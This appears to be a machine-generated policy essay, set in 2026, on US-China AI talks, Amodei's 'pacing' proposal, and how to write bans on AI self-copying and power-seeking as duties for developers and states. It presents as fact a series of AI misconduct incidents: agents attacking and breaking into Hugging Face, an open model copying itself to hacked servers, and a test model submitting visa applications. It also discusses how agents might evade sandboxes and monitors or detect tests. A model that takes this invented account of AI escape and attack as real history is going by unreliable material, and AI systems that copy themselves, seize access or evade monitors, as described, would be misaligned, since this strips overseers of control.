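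Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so, but he did not want to halt progress.

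Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly said they agreed.

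These were mostly statements of support, not promises to slow down. Each company could have slowed its own work at any time. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) attributes the reliance on joint action to competition between the companies, which the White House encouraged to protect the US lead over China. The companies faced much the same problem as the two states in the game.

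At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. But he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

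### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments did not agree to an AI slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) had reported before President Xi's state visit to Washington that experts thought such an agreement unlikely. On 24 September, Xi told President Trump that their countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He wanted them to keep AI under human control and use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange by November, and to set up the channel for reporting AI incidents.

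When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. It would limit how armies use AI but would not stop a system from escaping during a test.

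Bessent's account deserves some caution. In September the White House said that the two leaders had even agreed on the name "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's statement did not use that name.

The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. In the interview announcing the military understanding, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

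Lonergan sees the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. She does not expect it to restrain innovation in the United States or China, or to change the balance of power between them. She looks to similar measures between the United States and the Soviet Union for guidance. She argues that the United States and China both want to win but also worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons. China also fears for the security of the Communist Party.

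Such talks don't change the game's payoffs. They could still help by giving each side more reason to expect restraint from the other, or by bringing their estimates of the danger closer together. That is a reasonable aim for a first agreement, but if both governments thought the risk was low, better communication would reduce misunderstandings without stopping them from racing.

### Why a government might still race

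A government might want its rival to slow down for safety while it continued at full speed. Lifland and Halstead's group, the AI Futures Project, replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models and algorithms to steal and weaker models whose outputs they could train on, a method called distillation. This reduces the advantage of free riding but does not remove it. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips and good ideas could still overtake American laboratories that had agreed to wait, and after that the American slowdown would no longer hold China back.

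Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a domestic slowdown would take many years to bring the risk very low, far longer than America's lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then it would go as slowly as it could without losing. The pause might persuade China that the danger is real, but China might also conclude that it could catch up by prolonging the talks.

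Secrecy makes free riding easier. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could tell the American public whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, but as Wagman points out, they would not tell Beijing whether another American laboratory was continuing in secret. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible but thinks a treaty could work without it, provided governments made detection likely enough and the consequences serious enough to deter cheating. Some of her warning signs, such as an unusual rise in the use of computing power, might be visible from outside, but others, such as attempts to manipulate tests, would be visible mainly to the developer.

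Each government may also believe that only the other side's systems are dangerous. Smith wants to make China "properly scared" of AI, but Americans disagree about the danger as well. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something equally bad was 5 to 10 percent, and the average was 15 to 20 percent. These figures concern AI as a whole, not one state's project, so they don't measure r directly. Still, they are below one third, so people who hold such views might race if they thought losing the race would be as bad as losing control, but might not if they thought losing control would be far worse.

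Incidents can change beliefs. Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face as one reason for wanting to slow down, and a government could react the same way. Joint study of real incidents would therefore be useful even if it produced no rules. Public alarm is a less reliable guide to whether a government will seek an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports an early October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast. But people who want a slowdown also worry about jobs, inequality and electricity, and an American president could satisfy many of them without an agreement with China.

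Finally, talk of safety may be a way of getting ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to the American position as a whole, since Amodei presents pacing as compatible with keeping the United States' lead. As a precedent, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946 but would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused.

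One test of a proposal's sincerity is whether the proposer has to give something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem in a related case, in which the United States wants to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is more credible if the state making it would lose a lot by breaking it. But the paper points out that a loss that looks large today may look trivial to a state that is about to dominate all others, and that a government with good intentions may be replaced by one without them.

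The same difficulties affect safety agreements, though less severely. A state that agrees not to build an uncontrollable system can let its rival check its conduct while the two are still roughly equal, whereas the rival has to believe a promise about the use of overwhelming power even after the state has that power. The danger would be greater if one of them found a way to control such a system and no longer shared the other's fear.

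### Does the agreement still need a threat?

It does if either side is tempted to cheat. Suppose that a state puts the risk at 20 percent, so that secretly racing alone is worth 4.8 and keeping the agreement is worth 4. If the other side discovers the cheating early, with probability d, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth:

d + 4.8(1 − d)

This falls below 4 once the chance of early discovery exceeds about 21 percent. Even a state that saw no risk would keep the agreement if the chance exceeded 40 percent. Both figures assume that the other side is keeping the agreement. The threat is believable because a state that discovers it alone has been holding back does better by racing, and carrying out the threat doesn't require missiles or sanctions. MAIM's threat to sabotage a rival's project would be a stronger penalty, but it would also be much more likely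 to start a war.

Carrying out a threat to return to the race would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so milder penalties may be a better first response. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering where Wagman chaired a group on risk, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then treat those countries with more suspicion, which raises the cost of doing business there. A country can be listed for poor precautions, without proof that it wanted criminals to use its banks.

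Such penalties would suit broken promises about testing or inspection better than an honest accident. If a system escaped from a careful project and the other side responded by withdrawing from the agreement, both sides would lose its protection just after learning that they needed it. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies handled many incidents by exchanging messages through their naval attachés and discussing the details at the next annual meeting.

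## How can a ban on machine behavior be written as duties for people and states?

Governments that want to prevent a loss of control can only promise things that people do. "No AI system may copy itself without human approval" is an order to a machine, which cannot sign a treaty or appear in court. The Chicago Convention of 1944 regulates aircraft by requiring each state to certify that the aircraft on its register are airworthy before they fly abroad, and the state in turn makes demands on manufacturers and airlines. A treaty on AI could likewise oblige states to pass and enforce laws that bind developers.

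### Five duties in place of one ban

The table rewrites the ban on copying as five duties.

| Duty | Who holds it | What counts as a breach | What an unapproved copy would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Show** before testing or release that the system will not copy itself | The developer; the state must refuse permission if the evidence is too weak | Going ahead without permission, or giving false evidence | Evidence that the developer's case was wrong |
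| **Contain** the system during tests | Whoever runs the test, including a government institute | Testing without the required safeguards | Evidence of a breach, or a breach in itself if the rule is strict |
| **Watch** for copying | The developer, and any company whose computers run the system | Leaving out the monitoring or ignoring its alerts | Evidence of a breach only if nobody noticed in time |
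| **Stop it and tell others** | Whoever runs the system, then that party's government | Acting or reporting too late | No breach, but the deadline starts to run |
| **Pay** for the harm | The developer or operator; the state pays what they cannot | Refusing to pay | No breach, but whoever holds the duty must pay for any harm |

An unintended copy is therefore not necessarily a breach of any of these duties. Governments could make it one by promising to prevent such copies, not just to try to. That promise is probably best suited to containment during testing, because a tester chooses the computer, the network and the timing, while a company with millions of customers controls much less of what happens after release.

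Lawmakers could also compromise by presuming a breach whenever a system escapes, unless the tester shows that it took every required precaution. This presumption would suit AI because the tester usually holds the records. American juries may reason this way without any new rule. Monroy, a litigation consultant, warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

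Models that anyone can download fit the scheme badly. One example is Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to hacked servers in Palisade's tests. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot monitor or stop the copies, so those duties pass to whoever runs the model, perhaps a student with a rented server. The ban then depends almost entirely on what the developer had to show before release.

### Proof in advance

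The duty to show safety beforehand is the most demanding of the five. Stuart Russell and his colleagues on the World Economic Forum's council want developers to give high-confidence guarantees, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. They regard formal proof as the gold standard for software. They also want built-in safeguards in case the safety argument is wrong, such as a monitor that automatically shuts the system down when it detects a violation. They think a red line that a developer could satisfy with a simple output filter would do little to improve safety engineering.

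In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell illustrates the standard with a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown. The American regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is looser, at one in 10,000 a year, though designers of newer reactors claim far lower risks. Aircraft manufacturers conventionally have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

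Testing alone could not establish anything like this for an AI system. Suppose that a system has a probability p of copying itself in any one task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through n test runs without copying itself is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them, a tester can be 95 percent confident that:

p < 3/n (approximately)

Showing that p is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs, which a large company could manage. But if customers give the system a billion tasks a year, a one-in-a-million chance per task would produce about a thousand copies a year. To keep the chance of even one copy in a year below one in a million, p must be below one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which would take three quadrillion clean runs to confirm. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

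Nuclear engineers cannot test for such rare events either, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. An AI developer might try the same calculation with a sandbox, a monitor and a block on large outgoing files. But these failures may not be independent, because a capable agent, unlike a faulty valve, may look for a way past all three safeguards. If it finds one in one case out of a thousand, the real risk is at least one in a thousand.

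The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers of today's language models probably could not supply such proof, and gives two reasons. Developers do not understand how the models reach their outputs, so they cannot make precise statements about what a model will never do. If they did understand, they would probably find that the model does cross the line, because it learned by imitating people, and people try to preserve themselves. Even a low average error rate would not be enough, because attackers search for the rare prompt that works.

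Proofs about the system that contains the AI are more promising. Computer scientists have mathematically verified a small operating-system kernel called seL4, and they might do the same for a gateway that stops model weights from leaving a building. Such a proof would not cover hardware flaws or an employee whom the AI persuaded to carry the weights out.

### Would this amount to a ban on development?

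If no one may run a system without the proof, and no developer can supply it, the rule stops development of the most capable models. Some of the advocates hardly dispute this. The essay argues that the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself, whether or not developers can achieve it, and that developers who fail to reach it must "go back to the drawing board".

Russell hopes that developers would respond to the rule by building AI differently. He wants systems that are safe by construction. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he rejects building a system first and making it safe later, which he compares to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. The rule would then ban one way of building AI and leave others open. But nobody has shown that another method can match the abilities of language models, so for now the rule would affect the leading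 companies much as a general ban would. A country that adopted the rule alone would also hold back its own companies while its rivals carried on.

Governments could soften the rule but keep its principle by requiring different evidence at different stages, since a developer can't have test results before the first test. Before testing, the developer would have to show only that the containment is adequate, and before release, how the system behaves. A developer could also clear a weak model by showing that it can't copy itself even when told to. This exemption covers fewer models every year, because the ability has spread from the largest systems to models that anyone can download.

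Somebody also has to judge the evidence. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. One proposal was for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and license independent certifiers to check whether each model meets it. A company that failed the check could lose its license to operate. The participants also suggested tying stricter safety cases to particular advances in capability, though they had not defined those advances. Some worried that a sudden rise in capabilities would leave no time to prepare a safety case.

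### What counts as copying?

The five duties can work only if regulators can define what each one forbids. Copying is an identifiable event, but a ban on it still needs careful wording. Data centers routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and an agent may launch helpers that run on the same model, without anyone approving each copy. A workable rule would let an authorized person approve copies in advance, up to a stated number and on named computers. It would also have to define who is authorized, or an agent could comply by persuading a stranger to agree.

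One possible rule is that no system may cause its weights, or a new system of similar ability, to run on a computer that its operator has not approved. The phrase "of similar ability" covers a system that trains a successor instead of copying itself. It also makes the rule somewhat vague, since regulators would have to decide how similar the new system must be to count.

### Power-seeking, the hard case

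The Beijing statement forbids systems from increasing their power and influence "unduly". The red lines essay asks whether this would cover giving a persuasive answer, or obtaining more computing power for a user's harmless task. It tentatively suggests forbidding any action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in the future. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized a similar idea mathematically in 2021. They measured an agent's power in a given situation by how well it could achieve a goal from there, averaged over many possible goals.

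This definition is testable, but it singles out the wrong behavior. Suppose an agent can complete 40 of 100 varied tasks. It installs a free programming tool, as any engineer might, and can now complete 60. Another agent steals an administrator's password and goes from 40 tasks to 45. By this measure the first agent gained four times as much power, though only the second did anything alarming. The theft is wrong because nobody gave permission, and the definition does not mention permission.

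The essay's alternative is a list of special cases. Such a list might forbid a system from obtaining passwords, money or computing power that no authorized person gave it, keeping access after its task has ended, or obstructing people who try to change it or switch it off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have violated at least the first item. But a list based on permission does not cover an agent that gains influence with everyone's consent. A company might let an agent handle its purchasing, then its budget, then its hiring. Each step would be authorized, but by the end the managers might find it very hard to overrule the agent.

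Another option is to regulate what people give the system. Some of the experts in London wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial and cloud computing services. An inspector can check this much more easily than an agent's motives, and the rule would make it harder for a model to copy itself or seek power. The experts also recognized that a capable model might find a hidden way in or persuade people to act for it.

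### What AI researchers think of red lines

The difficulty extends beyond power-seeking. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

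A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Regulators can measure a benchmark score, but a harmless system might exceed the threshold and a dangerous one might stay below it. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger more closely, but nobody can say when a system has crossed it. The two definitions of power-seeking involve the same trade-off.

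Other objections concerned timing and enforcement. One researcher at a leading company thought any threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight and might ban useful progress. A former company researcher said a line could handicap beneficial work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". There was some sympathy for crude rules, though, and one participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

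Almost all participants favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Of the five duties, they wanted the duties to watch and to tell, without the duty to prove safety first. That would give governments information but no agreed point at which they had to act on it.

Field and colleagues do not claim that their interviews represent opinion across the whole field. They did not choose participants at random, and they used Anthropic's Claude to help sort the interviews by position. The interviews took place almost a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some views. They were mainly about automated research, where progress is gradual. The gap between what a red line forbids and the danger it is meant to prevent is probably smaller for copying, because an unapproved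 copy on a stranger's computer is already part of what people fear.

### What existing texts require

Governments have written few rules of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Prohibitions concerned what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

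The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. It lists self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk. The code is voluntary, and signing it is one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to proceed if a model doesn't meet those criteria.

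China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI systems might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. The framework is only guidance, but China does require providers of generative AI to show in advance that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it should refuse. This shows that a government can make developers pass a test before release, although a 5 percent failure rate would be far too high for self-replication.

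US President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

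| | EU code of practice | Chinese framework | US accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Show** | Assess the risk and report to the EU's AI Office before release | Recommends risk assessment and testing | No proof before release |
| **Contain** | Protect the weights, including from the model itself | General advice on security | Ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| **Watch** | Monitor the model after release | Recommends monitoring | All four layers of control |
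| **Stop and tell** | Restrict or withdraw an unsafe model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Recommends emergency stops and shared warnings | Fix problems; report them inside the company |
| **Pay** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Of the three, the American wording on hacking comes closest to a promise of a result. If companies must "ensure" that their models never enter other systems in unintended ways, every unintended break-in is a breach. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight.

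The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

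The administration is also moving towards a duty to notify the government. According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), the administration's AI task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them is to build a reporting system, though they discussed no new rules at their first official meeting (Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A separate, unpublished framework may also impose something like a burden of proof on developers of advanced models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the framework as a licensing system in practice, but outsiders cannot tell what a developer has to demonstrate under it.

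A duty that begins when a model is publicly released would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for their own use.
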